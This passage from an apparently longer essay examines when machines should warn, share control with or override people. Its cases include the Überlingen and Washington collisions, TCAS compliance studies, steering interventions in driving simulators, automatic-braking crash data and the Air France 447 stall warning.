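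An assistant that answers open-ended questions can also repeat the pilot's mistakes. The icing aid made its own diagnosis from the aircraft's data, but a pilot who mistakes tailplane ice for wing ice may ask an assistant how to recover from a wing stall and get accurate instructions for the wrong problem. The advice then offers no protection when the pilot most needs it. An assistant connected to the aircraft's sensors could check the pilot's diagnosis against the data before answering. One that receives only the pilot's words can at best ask what the pilot is seeing and feeling, which takes time.

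Even a quick answer takes too long in the fastest emergencies. If a 20-word reply appears after three seconds, a pilot who reads four words a second finishes reading it eight seconds after asking. The pilot rolling in cloud, who has ten seconds to act, then has two left. The situation may also have changed since the pilot asked, as when an "Abort" message arrives just before V1. A startled pilot needs one short instruction and is even less able to use a paragraph.

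For faults that develop over minutes, a language model could recommend an action and also give the sign that would show the recommendation to be wrong, which the icing displays did not do. For example, advice to treat a stall as a tailplane stall could add that shaking in the airframe instead of the controls points to a wing stall. This keeps most of the speed of a plain command and prompts pilots to make the comparison that those with the command display failed to make.

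## Collision orders to pilots: Überlingen and Washington

A pilot with minutes to spare can check a machine's advice before acting on it. But stopping to check a command to avoid another aircraft can be a mistake, because the other crew may already be following a coordinated command. Since the early 1990s, many airliners have carried a system that issues these commands, so there is plenty of evidence about whether pilots obey them.

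### From "traffic" to "climb"

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) works independently of air traffic control. It sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply automatically and usually report altitude. It uses the replies to calculate each aircraft's distance and closing speed. Dividing distance by closing speed gives roughly the time until the two aircraft are closest. For example, two aircraft one nautical mile apart and closing at 200 knots are about 18 seconds from their closest point.

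When that time gets short and the altitudes are too similar, a recorded voice calls "Traffic, traffic" and the other aircraft's symbol changes shape and colour on a display. This traffic advisory is a status cue, and the crew should look for the other aircraft but not manoeuvre yet. If the danger grows, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, which is a command cue such as "Climb, climb", with a green band on the instruments to show the vertical speed to fly. Resolution advisories never include turns. If both aircraft have the full system, the two units coordinate by radio so that one crew gets "climb" and the other "descend".

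The designers of the collision-avoidance system TCAS assume that the pilot starts to respond within five seconds and then accelerates up or down at a quarter of the force of gravity. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, calculate that an aircraft in level flight needs another 3.1 seconds to reach the usual climb or descent rate of 1,500 feet a minute. With 36 seconds' warning, it would end up about 740 feet above or below its original height. If the other crew did the same in the opposite direction, the aircraft would be nearly 1,500 feet apart vertically.

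### Two orders for one crew

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 carrying 69 people and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was handling both aircraft while a colleague rested, a night-time practice their employer had tolerated for years. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation agency, the BFU, gives the sequence of events.

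| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | Controller begins an instruction to descend quickly to 35,000 feet | |
| 36 | Crew starts down; TCAS: "climb, climb" | TCAS: "descend, descend" |
| 34 | | Crew starts down |
| 29 | Controller repeats the instruction | |
| 22 | | TCAS: "increase descent" |
| 13 | | Crew reports its "TCAS descent" by radio |
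| 8 | TCAS: "increase climb" | |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's copilot, who had no official duties on that flight, said that the system was calling for a climb. The captain answered, "He is guiding us down." The pilot at the controls pulled back briefly and the descent stopped steepening, but the controller repeated the instruction to descend and the pilot pushed forward again. The controller also told the crew that the other aircraft was to their right, when it was to their left. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

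Either plan could have worked on its own. Both aircraft had descended about 1,100 feet when they met, so if one crew had stayed level, the other would have passed well below. The Boeing's pilots obeyed TCAS and descended into the path of a crew that was obeying the controller. The result of a coordinated command depends on both crews, whereas the result of the roll arrow or the icing display depends on only one. If one crew moves the opposite way to its command, the other can make things worse by obeying.

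The best argument for giving TCAS priority over the controller is that when both crews always follow the same rule, each has a good idea of what the other will do. The controller may have information that TCAS lacks, such as the position of a third aircraft without a working transponder. But at Überlingen the controller instructed only one crew, and the Boeing's pilots did not report their own TCAS command until 23 seconds after TCAS issued it.

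No such rule was clearly in force. The BFU found the regulations and manuals on TCAS incomplete and partly contradictory. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation, later made it explicit that pilots must follow a resolution advisory even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

Engineers also changed the software. *TCAS RA not Followed* (2017), by the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, explains that the older version could fail to reverse its commands when two aircraft climbed or descended together within 100 feet of the same height. Version 7.1 detects that one crew isn't complying and reverses its command to the other crew, if at least ten seconds have passed since the first command and at least four remain. At Überlingen, that would have left 22 seconds in which to tell the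 Boeing to climb.

*TCAS RA Survey*, an online summary of research on compliance, describes two incidents in 2011 that show the problem continued after the rule change. In June, the crew of a business jet over Switzerland followed a controller's clearance to descend while TCAS was commanding them to climb, and passed an airliner with 50 feet of vertical separation. In November, one of two Boeing 757s kept descending despite a "climb" command. The other had already begun to descend as TCAS commanded when TCAS reversed its command and had it climb instead. The two did not collide.

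### How often pilots obey

Resolution advisories are rare. Drozdowski and Michalski (2020), in *What's going on up there?*, examined radar recordings of more than nine million flight hours in Europe and found about one advisory for every 6,567 hours. They reported that pilots followed only 38 per cent of the commands within eight seconds and flew in the opposite direction in response to 34 per cent.

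That method counted an aircraft as flying the opposite way if it was still descending eight seconds after a "climb" command, even if the pilot had nearly stopped the descent. In a 2021 revision of the study, Michalski and Drozdowski added a second method that allowed for the pilot's reaction time and the aircraft's acceleration. The table gives the second method's results at eight seconds.

| Command | Number | Followed | Response too weak | No response | Opposite | Excessive |
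|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 148 | 29% | 41% | 24% | 3% | 3% |
| Descend | 122 | 34% | 35% | 23% | 4% | 4% |
| Level off (stop descending) | 282 | 69% | 23% | 3% | 0% | 5% |
| Level off (stop climbing) | 342 | 62% | 32% | 2% | 0% | 4% |
| All | 894 | 55% | 31% | 9% | 1% | 4% |

The better results for "level off" may overstate how readily pilots obey TCAS. It often issues that command to an aircraft approaching its assigned altitude at high speed, whose pilot would soon have levelled off anyway. "Climb" and "descend" are better tests of obedience, and pilots fully followed only about three in ten of those commands. The results were worst for aircraft in level flight. Of the 38 that received either command, two followed it and 24 did not respond at all. These numbers are small, and radar shows only approximately what a pilot did.

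Pilots' own reports suggest better compliance. EUROCONTROL surveyed 3,800 pilots from 90 countries and estimated that they fail to follow about 11 per cent of resolution advisories. The two results may be largely consistent, because 11 per cent is close to the share of advisories in the radar study that drew no response or an opposite one, and pilots who respond too weakly may well believe that they have complied.

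The most common reason for not following a command (45 per cent of cases) was that the pilot could see the other aircraft or was already avoiding it. In another 15 per cent, pilots said the command had ended before they could act, and in 11 per cent they were too close to the ground. *TCAS RA Survey* counts about 38 per cent of the cases as possibly legitimate, but excludes those in which the pilot relied on seeing the traffic. A pilot may be looking at the wrong aircraft, and even the right one may be about to climb or descend in response to its own command. The summary also reports that pilots tend to react better in real encounters if their training included unexpected commands.

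### Washington, January 2025

On the night of 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with a regional jet landing at Reagan National Airport near Washington, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), mainly blames the FAA, which had placed a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path, had not acted on evidence of the risk, and had relied too heavily on pilots to see and avoid each other.

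About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter's crew that a jet was "circling" to land on runway 33, but the word "circling" is missing from the helicopter's recording. The jet was then 6.5 nautical miles away in the dark, one of five approaching from the south. The instructor pilot reported having it in sight and asked to stay clear of it visually. The NTSB concluded that the instructor had not positively identified the jet and that the crew did not expect it to be in their way. Seventeen seconds before the collision, the controller told them to pass behind it, but one of the helicopter's pilots was pressing the transmit switch, which blocked those words. The helicopter was also above the route's maximum altitude.

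The jet's pilots knew less. They could hear the controller but not the helicopter, which was using another frequency. They were hand-flying a turn towards a runway they had agreed to use a few minutes earlier. Nineteen seconds before the collision, TCAS issued the spoken alert "Traffic, traffic", which did not indicate where to look, and neither pilot mentioned it. They pulled up about one second before impact.

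The airliner's pilots never got a "climb" command because they were only 448 feet above the ground. TCAS suppresses all such commands, called resolution advisories, below 900 feet in a descent and 1,100 feet in a climb. It also silences spoken traffic advisories below 400 feet in a descent and 600 feet in a climb, so the pilots were only just high enough to hear "Traffic, traffic." *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Wagner, 2026), a presentation to the board, describes the limits on commands as a trade-off to reduce nuisance alerts. When engineers set the limits, aircraft waiting on the ground could trigger commands in aircraft coming in to land. Newer transponders report whether an aircraft is on the ground, which would prevent many of these alerts, but nobody lowered the limits.

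At high altitude, a traffic advisory with no command after it suggests that the danger has not become urgent. This inference fails at 448 feet because the system suppresses commands at that height, but a pilot has to know the limit to realise this. Investigators asked five of the airline's pilots about the limits, and only one gave the correct height for resolution advisories.

### What other equipment would have shown

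The investigators simulated the encounter with equipment that the aircraft didn't have, or had but couldn't use. One option was ADS-B In, which receives positions broadcast by other aircraft and traffic information relayed from the ground. Another was ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, which has a version for airliners (Xa) and one for helicopters (Xr).

| Equipment | Simulated result |
|---|---|
| ADS-B In alerts in the jet | Spoken alerts giving the helicopter's direction 59 and 35 seconds before the collision |
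| Traffic app on the helicopter crew's tablets | Alert 48 seconds before the collision |
| ACAS Xa in the jet, current height limits | Traffic advisory 8 seconds earlier than with TCAS, but no command |
| TCAS in the jet, commands allowed down to 300 feet | Risk of a near-collision more than 65% lower |
| ACAS Xa in the jet, commands allowed down to 300 feet | Risk more than 90% lower |
| Draft version of ACAS Xr in the helicopter | Risk more than 50% lower |

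The tablet app was on board, but the crew's helmets couldn't receive its sound, and Army pilots said flying low on these routes was too demanding to keep looking down at a screen on their thigh.

The percentages are optimistic, because the simulated pilots obeyed every command, five seconds after the first and three seconds after any later one. Real pilots in Europe fully followed fewer than a third of "climb" commands. The simulations also covered only this encounter, so they can't show how many needless climbs a lower limit would cause at busy airports. The NTSB therefore asked the FAA to study lower limits for ACAS X and require them only if they prove safe.

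By March 2025, the FAA had closed the stretch of helicopter route where the collision happened and barred the use of some runways during certain helicopter flights. The NTSB recommended requiring ADS-B In wherever aircraft must already broadcast their position, and fitting ACAS X to new aircraft and to existing ones that must carry TCAS. When it published its report in January 2026, no US rule required either.

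### Probabilities and costs in ACAS X

TCAS compares an encounter with fixed thresholds. ACAS X instead estimates what might happen next and chooses the action with the lowest expected cost. Its designers assign a very high cost to a collision and much lower ones to issuing a command, strengthening it or reversing it. For each situation s and action a (a particular command, or none), a computer works out

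Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · min Q(s′, a′).

Here c is the immediate cost, P is the probability that the situation a moment later will be s′, and the last term is the cost of the best action from there. The computer does this calculation in advance for a huge number of situations and stores the results in a table. In flight, the system estimates the current situation, allowing for measurement errors, and looks up the action with the lowest cost.

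The formula includes the option of waiting. Suppose, using invented numbers, a collision carries a penalty of 10,000 and a command a penalty of 5. Issuing the command now would leave a collision risk of 2 in 10,000, so its expected penalty is 5 + 2 = 7. Waiting a few seconds would leave a higher risk of 4 in 10,000, but four times in five the other aircraft would turn away and no command would be needed. The expected penalty for waiting is then 1 + 4 = 5, so the system waits. Once waiting would leave a risk of 8 in 10,000, its expected penalty rises to 9, above the 7 for issuing the command now, and the system issues the command. Such a system can therefore cut nuisance alerts without a fixed time threshold. The reasoning is the same as in the simplified rule for choosing between cueing and override, repeated from moment to moment.

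FAA studies cited by the NTSB found that ACAS Xa improves safety by 20 per cent and reduces alerts by 65 per cent compared with TCAS. Those results come from simulations, because no airliner was using ACAS Xa when the NTSB report came out. They also depend on the penalties the designers chose, since a higher penalty for needless commands produces fewer alerts and more risk. The height limits override the calculation, so in Washington ACAS Xa would have withheld the "climb" command, as TCAS did.

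### Letting the autopilot obey

If crews often respond late or weakly, the autopilot can fly the command for them. EUROCONTROL identified this as the only available cockpit measure that could limit the harm when pilots do not follow a command correctly. 50skyshades' *risks from in flight pilot error persist* reports that Airbus built such a function into the A380 and A350 partly because it feared that pilots would react too slowly or wrongly. The function overrides the pilots, but they can veto it by disconnecting the autopilot.

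The veto matters because an autopilot can make a coordinated command more dependable only if neither crew intervenes. In *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013), pilots complied fully in 68 per cent of test runs. Having the autopilot carry out the advisories raised that share but greatly reduced compliance with "crossing climbs", in which one aircraft must climb through the other's altitude. Pilots may have intervened because the manoeuvre seemed to take them towards the other aircraft.

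The function also needs a command to follow, and the aircraft can respond by itself only if the autopilot is engaged. The jet at Washington had no such command, and its crew had disconnected the autopilot two and a half minutes before the collision to fly the approach by hand.

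## Cars that warn, resist or act

Airline pilots practise obeying collision-avoidance commands, but most drivers get no further training after their driving test. *Smart Collaboration Between Humans and Machines Based on Mutual Understanding* (Inagaki, 2008) gives this as one reason why a rule that suits aircraft, such as leaving the final decision to the human, may not suit cars. In a driving simulator, researchers can test cueing, shared control and override in the same emergency.

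### A lane change towards an unseen car

*Design of a Steering Protection System for Collision Avoidance in Lane-change* (Itoh and Inagaki, 2012) reports the most direct comparison of these three approaches. In a driving simulator, people began to change lanes while another vehicle was in their blind spot. The car either sounded an alert, made the steering wheel harder to turn, or cancelled the driver's steering. Drivers could still steer against the resistance, but they could not override the cancellation.

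The override prevented the most collisions. The heavier steering wheel, a form of shared control, prevented about as many as the alert, probably because some drivers saw nothing in the mirror and turned the wheel despite the resistance.

Makoto Itoh later worked with Husam Muslim on three more simulator experiments, with 130 drivers in all. Their paper, *Design and Evaluation of Adaptive Collision Avoidance Systems*, summarises the experiments, and Muslim's doctoral thesis, *Design and Evaluation of Semi-automated Steering Interventions for Avoiding Collisions* (Alzamili, 2020), gives more detail.

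In the first experiment, 48 drivers travelling at 80 kilometres an hour repeatedly came up behind a slower vehicle and moved out to pass it. The system intervened if they turned the wheel more than about two degrees towards a vehicle that was within five metres or two seconds of them. For half the drivers, the system raised the torque needed to turn the wheel from 1 newton metre to as much as 9.6. For the other half, it took over the steering and kept the car in its lane, while the driver still controlled the speed.

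The system could not detect some hazards. In one case, a car came up fast from behind in the next lane. In another, the system kept the driver from hitting a motorbike in the blind spot, and then the vehicle ahead stopped suddenly. Braking alone could hardly prevent a crash with that vehicle, so the driver had to steer.

| Hazard | Collision with | Heavier wheel | Override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the system's abilities | Vehicle in the next lane | 6 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
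| Within the system's abilities | Vehicle ahead | 1 of 48 | 3 of 48 |
| Beyond the system's abilities | Vehicle in the next lane | 23 of 48 | 20 of 48 |
| Beyond the system's abilities | Vehicle ahead | 9 of 48 | 20 of 48 |

The override prevented every side collision it was designed to stop, but drivers using it hit the vehicle ahead more than twice as often when the hazard was one it couldn't handle. *機械はヒューマンエラー事故を防止できる* (Inagaki, 2018), an essay in Japanese on whether machines can prevent accidents caused by human error, raises the same problem using the example of a full petrol tanker that brakes suddenly in front of a car. If braking can't prevent the collision, a system that blocks the steering removes the driver's only way to avoid it.

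### When drivers don't understand the intervention

During an override, turning the wheel no longer changed the car's direction. Many drivers kept turning it, and they turned it further and took longer to brake than drivers with the heavier wheel. Alzamili suggests that the automatic steering distracted them, and that the heavier wheel kept drivers more alert because it still steered the car.

Drivers accepted the override more readily than the heavier wheel when the override could handle the hazard, and less readily when it couldn't. Earlier experiments at Tsukuba also found that acceptance depended on the situation. Inagaki and Itoh (2006) report in *Driver Behavior Monitoring. Part I. Application to Adaptive Automation Implementation* that automatic interventions greatly reduced accidents, but drivers didn't always appreciate them when they didn't understand what the machine was trying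 to do. Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai (2007) report in *Support by Warning or by Action* that people accepted a machine that acted on its own initiative as long as it could not surprise them.

Those findings may explain why drivers in the 2012 comparison accepted the blocked lane change as readily as the alert, while drivers in earlier experiments had resisted it. But the experiments also differed in other ways, and none isolated the effect of surprise.

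In their second experiment, Muslim and Itoh widened the area in which the system could detect other vehicles. They added an adaptive version, which stiffened the wheel when the driver might see the hazard and took over the steering when the hazard was in the blind spot. Four groups of ten drivers each faced four hazards. Of the 40 hazardous lane changes in each condition, 27 ended in a collision without help, ten with the heavier wheel, five with the adaptive system and none with the override. But drivers trusted the adaptive system more than the override.

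These experiments favour override in several ways. The simulator didn't show the blind spot, so drivers couldn't check it over their shoulder as they could on a road. About a quarter of the lane changes in the second experiment were hazardous, far more than in ordinary driving. The experiments also didn't include interventions triggered by false alerts, so the results leave out any harm these would cause.

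A mistaken intervention may do less harm when the machine blocks the steering than when it intervenes in other ways. Inagaki and Sheridan point out that if the machine wrongly predicts a lane change and blocks the steering without sounding an alert, the driver may never notice. A false warning annoys the driver every time. But if the driver does want to change lanes and the machine wrongly classifies the lane as occupied, the block prevents a safe manoeuvre.

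In the third experiment, 42 drivers used the adaptive system over a month. On the first day, when they drove without help, they had 77 collisions in 168 hazardous lane changes. With the system, they had 26 on the second day, and after practical training they had eight on the third and none on the fourth. Muslim and Itoh credit the training. The training probably helped, but the drivers were also meeting the same kinds of hazard for the third and fourth times, and the experiment had no untrained group for comparison.

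### Haptic shared control

A wheel that becomes heavier resists the driver's movement but doesn't show which way to steer. Haptic shared control does, because a motor continuously turns the wheel towards the path the machine has chosen. ("Haptic" refers to the sense of touch.) In its simplest form, the motor's torque is

T = Ke.

Here e is the distance in metres between the machine's intended path and the car's. K is the stiffness, measured in newton metres of torque per metre of that distance, and it sets the machine's authority.

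Suppose K is 4 and the driver wants to pass a cyclist by keeping half a metre to the left of the machine's path. The motor pulls the wheel to the right with 2 newton metres, and the driver has to pull left equally hard to stay there. If the driver pulls with 3 newton metres, the car settles 0.75 metres from the machine's path. If K is 8, the same pull moves the car only 0.375 metres. These figures ignore the wheel's natural tendency to centre itself. A strong enough driver can always overpower the motor, but a higher stiffness makes this harder.

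Blending the two commands electronically can also produce a compromise, but the driver may not feel the disagreement. With haptic shared control, the driver feels the direction and strength of the disagreement. *Haptics based multi-level collaborative steering control for automated driving* compares this with riding a horse, where the rider uses the reins to show where to go and the horse can see danger for itself.

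### Continuous guidance or help at the edge of the lane

The motor can guide the driver all the time or only when the car strays too far. Researchers at Delft University of Technology compared these approaches with 32 drivers in a simulator. Each drove the same 12-kilometre road five times, once without help and once with each of four kinds of guidance. The computer kept the speed at 100 kilometres an hour, and there was no other traffic. The guidance depended on where the car would be in one second.

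Near the end of each drive, the researchers switched off the guidance without warning, just before a curve. The table compares that curve with an identical one earlier in the drive. Distances are in metres from the centre of the lane.

| Guidance | Average distance over the drive | Largest distance in the earlier curve | Largest distance in the curve after switch-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
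| Only beyond 0.5 m | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Starts at 0.5 m, continues to within 0.1 m | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| Continuous | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Continuous, double strength | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

All four kinds of guidance prevented the largest errors about equally well. Continuous guidance also kept the car closer to the centre the rest of the time, and drivers found the normal-strength version more satisfying than help that came on only beyond half a metre. Some called that version annoying and hard to interpret.

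Continuous guidance had an after-effect, a temporary change in steering after it stopped. With the double-strength version, drivers strayed two and a half times as far in the curve after switch-off as in the earlier curve. Threshold-triggered guidance had no clear after-effect, probably because drivers had been steering for themselves most of the time. The same reason may explain why the vibrators in the rotation chair left no detectable harm.

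Some drivers steered against the double-strength guidance, while others nearly let go of the wheel. With the guidance on and no hands on the wheel, the car would have averaged 0.16 metres from the centre, closer than the average unaided driver kept it. Drivers who had resisted continuous guidance most strongly tended to drift furthest towards the inside of the curve after it stopped, probably because the force they had been using against the motor now turned the car.

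The after-effects were brief, but losing the strong guidance did reduce the safety margin. In the final curve, after the guidance stopped, the shortest time in which a car would have left its lane averaged 3.7 seconds, compared with 5.2 seconds for unaided drivers. The Delft researchers argued that the after-effects were less dangerous than driving without continuous guidance, and unaided drivers did average only 2.4 seconds during the main part of the drive. But that figure came from more than ten kilometres of road and the 3.7 seconds from less than 400 metres, so the unaided drivers had many more chances to come close to the edge.

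Roozendaal, Johansson and colleagues (2020) tested similar designs in real trucks on a track. Continuous and threshold-triggered guidance had similar safety benefits, and people again preferred continuous guidance to the simplest threshold version.

Drivers may also offset some of the added safety by driving faster. The Delft experiment couldn't show this because the computer controlled the speed. In *Does haptic steering guidance instigate speeding*, Melman, de Winter and Abbink (2017) let 24 drivers choose their own speed in a narrow simulated lane. They drove about 7 kilometres an hour faster with continuous guidance than without it, but not significantly faster when guidance came on only near the edge or faded at high speed.

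### Changing the machine's authority

Steering guidance with a fixed stiffness doesn't suit both a driver steering around a pothole, who needs it to give way easily, and a drowsy driver drifting off the road, who may need a firm push. Zwaan, Petermeijer and Abbink (2019), in *Haptic shared steering control with an adaptive level of authority*, vary the system's authority according to how soon the car would leave its lane. Other engineers have tried to detect when a driver intends to change lanes, so that the guidance can support the manoeuvre instead of resisting it.

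The machine can look for signs of the driver's intentions in the driver's behaviour. Inagaki describes a program that counts how often a truck driver has looked in the side mirror over the previous ten seconds, and can detect an intended lane change a couple of seconds before it starts. Pressure sensors in the seat can show whether the driver is ready to brake or has both feet on the floor. Mental workload is harder to detect. The tip of the nose cools in some people when they think hard, but it can also cool when they are tense. Inagaki concluded that the methods need tuning to each driver.

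A machine can also use information about the driver to prepare without intervening. In an example from Inagaki and Itoh, a driver keeps checking the mirror for a gap in the next lane and may not be watching the car ahead. The computer readies the emergency brake without telling the driver, then brakes immediately if the car ahead brakes hard. Preparing early saves time without adding nuisance warnings.

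With haptic shared control, drivers can change their share of control over the wheel just by tensing or relaxing their muscles. Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues (2020), in *Who's the Boss*, compare this with systems in which the driver presses a button to take control or the machine takes control before a collision. Adjusting muscle tension is quick and natural for an alert driver, and a driver who faints gives up control automatically. But a startled driver may grip the wheel hard and so take more control when least able to use it.

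### Warnings and automatic braking in crash records

Simulators can't show how often these systems prevent crashes on real roads. The best real-world evidence concerns forward collision warning, which alerts a driver who is about to hit the vehicle ahead, and automatic emergency braking, which brakes if the driver doesn't respond in time.

In 2017 Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is funded by US insurers, compared police-reported crashes of cars that had these systems with crashes of the same models without them. In 2022 the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, which pools data from the US government and car makers, published a larger study of 47 million vehicles. The table shows how much less often cars with each system hit the vehicle ahead.

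| Study | System | Reduction in all such crashes | Reduction in those with injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance institute, 2017 | Warning alone | 27% | 20% |
| Insurance institute, 2017 | Warning and automatic braking | 50% | 56% |
| Government–industry partnership, 2022 | Warning alone | 16% | 19% |
| Government–industry partnership, 2022 | Warning and automatic braking | 49% | 53% |

The studies' estimates of the benefit are close for the two systems together but differ more for warnings alone. Warnings alone achieved about half of the combined benefit in the insurance institute's study and a third in the partnership's. Both results fit Inagaki and Sheridan's argument that a warning loses some of its benefit because the driver also has to respond to it.

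The partnership's update in January 2025 found that automatic braking had improved. It reduced these crashes by 46 per cent in cars from the model years 2015 to 2017, and by 52 per cent in those from 2021 to 2023.

In Cicchino's study, however, cars with both forward collision warning and automatic braking were struck from behind 20 per cent more often. If a car was previously as likely to be hit from behind as to hit the car ahead, the systems would add 20 crashes for every 50 they prevented. The net benefit would still be large, and it should grow as more of the cars behind have automatic braking too.

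### Who buys the systems, and who switches them off

People who pay extra for a safety system may already be more careful drivers. Cicchino compared cars of the same model, which removes differences between models but not all the differences between buyers. The remaining differences could make both warning and braking systems look better than they are. They matter less when comparing the two systems with each other, as long as similar people buy each.

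Researchers also often don't know how far each car was driven. A common solution is to compare crashes that the system could prevent with crashes it supposedly can't affect, such as being hit from behind. But if automatic braking makes being hit from behind more common, this method exaggerates its benefit. With Cicchino's figures, a true reduction of 50 per cent would appear as 58 per cent, because 0.5 divided by 1.2 is about 0.42.

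Crash studies usually record whether a car has a system, not whether the driver has left it on. If many drivers switch a system off, these studies will understate how much it helps when it is on. When insurance institute researchers checked nearly 1,000 cars at dealers' service centres, they found front crash prevention switched on in 93 per cent but lane-keeping aids in only 51 per cent. The crash figures for braking therefore probably don't need much correction, but those for lane-keeping aids might.

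Drivers may also become less careful. Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent 'Erroneous' Behaviour*, reports that Japanese regulators had emergency braking designed only to reduce the damage from a collision, not to prevent it, because they worried about this. Inagaki doubted that drivers would rely on a system that acts for a few seconds in rare emergencies, since they couldn't do anything else in that time. A driver who relies on cruise control, however, can relax or look for a turning.

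The argument is plausible for the car's own driver, but other drivers may respond too. *Trusting Other Vehicles' Automatic Emergency Braking Decreases Self-Protective Driving* reports two experiments in which people approached intersections where they might meet another car. When they believed the other car had automatic braking, they braked later, though they were no less likely to brake. In the second experiment, they braked later only when they trusted such systems more. A comparison of cars with and without automatic braking would miss any crashes between other cars caused by this later braking.

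### Phantom braking

Automatic braking can activate falsely and stop a car hard on an open road, which drivers call phantom braking. In 2022 the US road safety agency opened an investigation into about 416,000 Teslas after receiving 354 complaints in nine months. The complaints concerned cars using driver assistance, which includes cruise control as well as emergency braking. In 2024 the agency expanded a separate investigation of emergency braking to nearly three million Hondas, after reports linked unexpected braking to 47 crashes and 93 injuries. Honda suggested that some customers might not have understood the system's limitations.

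By a rough calculation, the systems in the Honda reports have prevented far more crashes than they caused. Cicchino estimated that warning and automatic braking on every US vehicle would have prevented almost a million rear-end crashes in 2014, when the country had about 260 million vehicles. At that rate, the systems would prevent more than 11,000 crashes a year in three million cars. The 47 reported crashes occurred over several years. Many others may have gone unreported, but the conclusion would hold even if the true number were a hundred times higher.

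This calculation includes only crashes. Phantom braking also frightens people, and a driver who experiences it may switch the system off and lose its protection in a real emergency.

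## Stall protection: Air France 447, Colgan 3407 and the 737 MAX

A stall warning is not always enough. Airline crews have stalled working aircraft while the warning was on, even though pilots learn stall recovery in their first hours of training and, unlike collision avoidance, it doesn't depend on what another crew does. Software meant to improve handling near the stall has also put two airliners into fatal dives.

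A wing stalls when the angle between it and the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, exceeds a critical value. The slower an aircraft flies, the larger this angle must be to hold it up. Lowering the nose reduces the angle, so it is the right response to a stall even when the aircraft is already falling.

### Air France 447: a warning

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic with 228 people on board. The captain was resting and two copilots were in the cockpit. According to the *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, ice crystals probably blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed from the pressure of the oncoming air. One speed display fell from about 275 knots to 60, and the autopilot disconnected.

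| Seconds after the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | One copilot takes the controls and pulls the nose up; two brief stall warnings follow |
| 11 | The other copilot says "we've lost the speeds" |
| 46 | The stall warning starts to sound continuously; the copilot flying selects full thrust and keeps pulling |
| About 61 | All three speed displays agree again, at 185 knots |
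| 97 | The captain returns |
| About 100 | The measured speeds become invalid and the warning stops, after 54 seconds |
| About 132 | The copilot flying lowers the nose and the warning returns |
| 263 | The aircraft hits the sea, killing everyone on board |

The airline's procedure for unreliable speed readings was to set a known nose angle and thrust, but neither copilot called for it. The nose rose to 11 degrees within ten seconds, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, losing speed until it stalled. At the end of the flight, the nose was still 16 degrees up, but the aircraft was falling about as fast as it was moving forward, so the air met the wing at roughly 60 degrees.

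The A330's computers normally keep the angle of attack below the stalling value, even if the pilot pulls the stick all the way back. When the speed readings failed on Air France 447, the computers switched to a mode called alternate law, which lacks this limit. The crew therefore lost the override and had only a cue, the stall warning, just when they had to start flying by hand.

The computers had detected that the airspeed readings were inconsistent, but the cockpit messages listed only the consequences, such as the change to alternate law. The pilots had to work out the cause themselves.

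### Why the warning stopped and came back

The stall warning is a voice calling "stall, stall", followed by a sound like a cricket. It starts when the angle of attack passes a threshold, which in cruise is only about 1.5 degrees above the normal angle. The sensors need enough airflow to measure the angle properly, so the designers made the computers reject their readings when all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, to prevent false warnings.

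Once Air France 447 was falling steeply, its probes no longer faced into the airflow, and the measured speeds dropped below 60 knots. This made the angle-of-attack readings invalid, so the stall warning stopped during the worst part of the stall. When the copilot lowered the nose, the measured speeds rose, the angle readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice, the copilot responded by pulling back, which silenced it.

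Anyone using the stall warning as feedback would have learned to do the opposite of what was needed. But this flaw did not cause the stall. The warning had sounded correctly and continuously for 54 seconds before it first cut out, and the BEA thought it was probably already too late to recover by then.

### Why the crew did not respond

Neither copilot mentioned the warning during those 54 seconds, so the investigators could only infer what they thought of it.

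Startle fits the pilots' behavior best in the first few seconds. The autopilot's disconnection surprised the copilots, and the one flying moved the stick almost from one side to the other while pulling back. The stress clearly continued, but startle alone is unlikely to explain the response to a stall warning that began 46 seconds later and lasted almost a minute.

At least one of the two copilots probably heard the stall warning. The copilot flying selected full thrust after it began, which the investigators considered a probable response to it. But both copilots may have missed it. An altitude alert had been sounding for much of the time since the autopilot disconnected, and the BEA cites research showing that people under a heavy workload can fail to notice alarms, especially when the alarms conflict with what they see. The display had also lost its stall speed marker, so nothing specific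 on the screen matched the spoken warning.

There is better evidence that the crew did not believe the stall warning. The BEA compared 17 similar events and found that crews noticed the warning, but many thought it inconsistent with the situation. Turbulence can set it off briefly when the aircraft is in no danger, which gives pilots a reason to dismiss it. The copilots may also have believed that an A330 cannot stall, which is true only while the normal protection is working.

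The copilot flying seems to have feared that the aircraft was going too fast, rather than stalling. Near the end of the 54 seconds, the copilot said "I have the impression we have speed", reduced the thrust to idle and then tried to extend the speed brakes, both of which are responses to excessive speed. The stalled wing was shaking the aircraft, and pilots had learned to associate such shaking with flying too fast as well as with a stall, although on the A330 it happens only near a stall.

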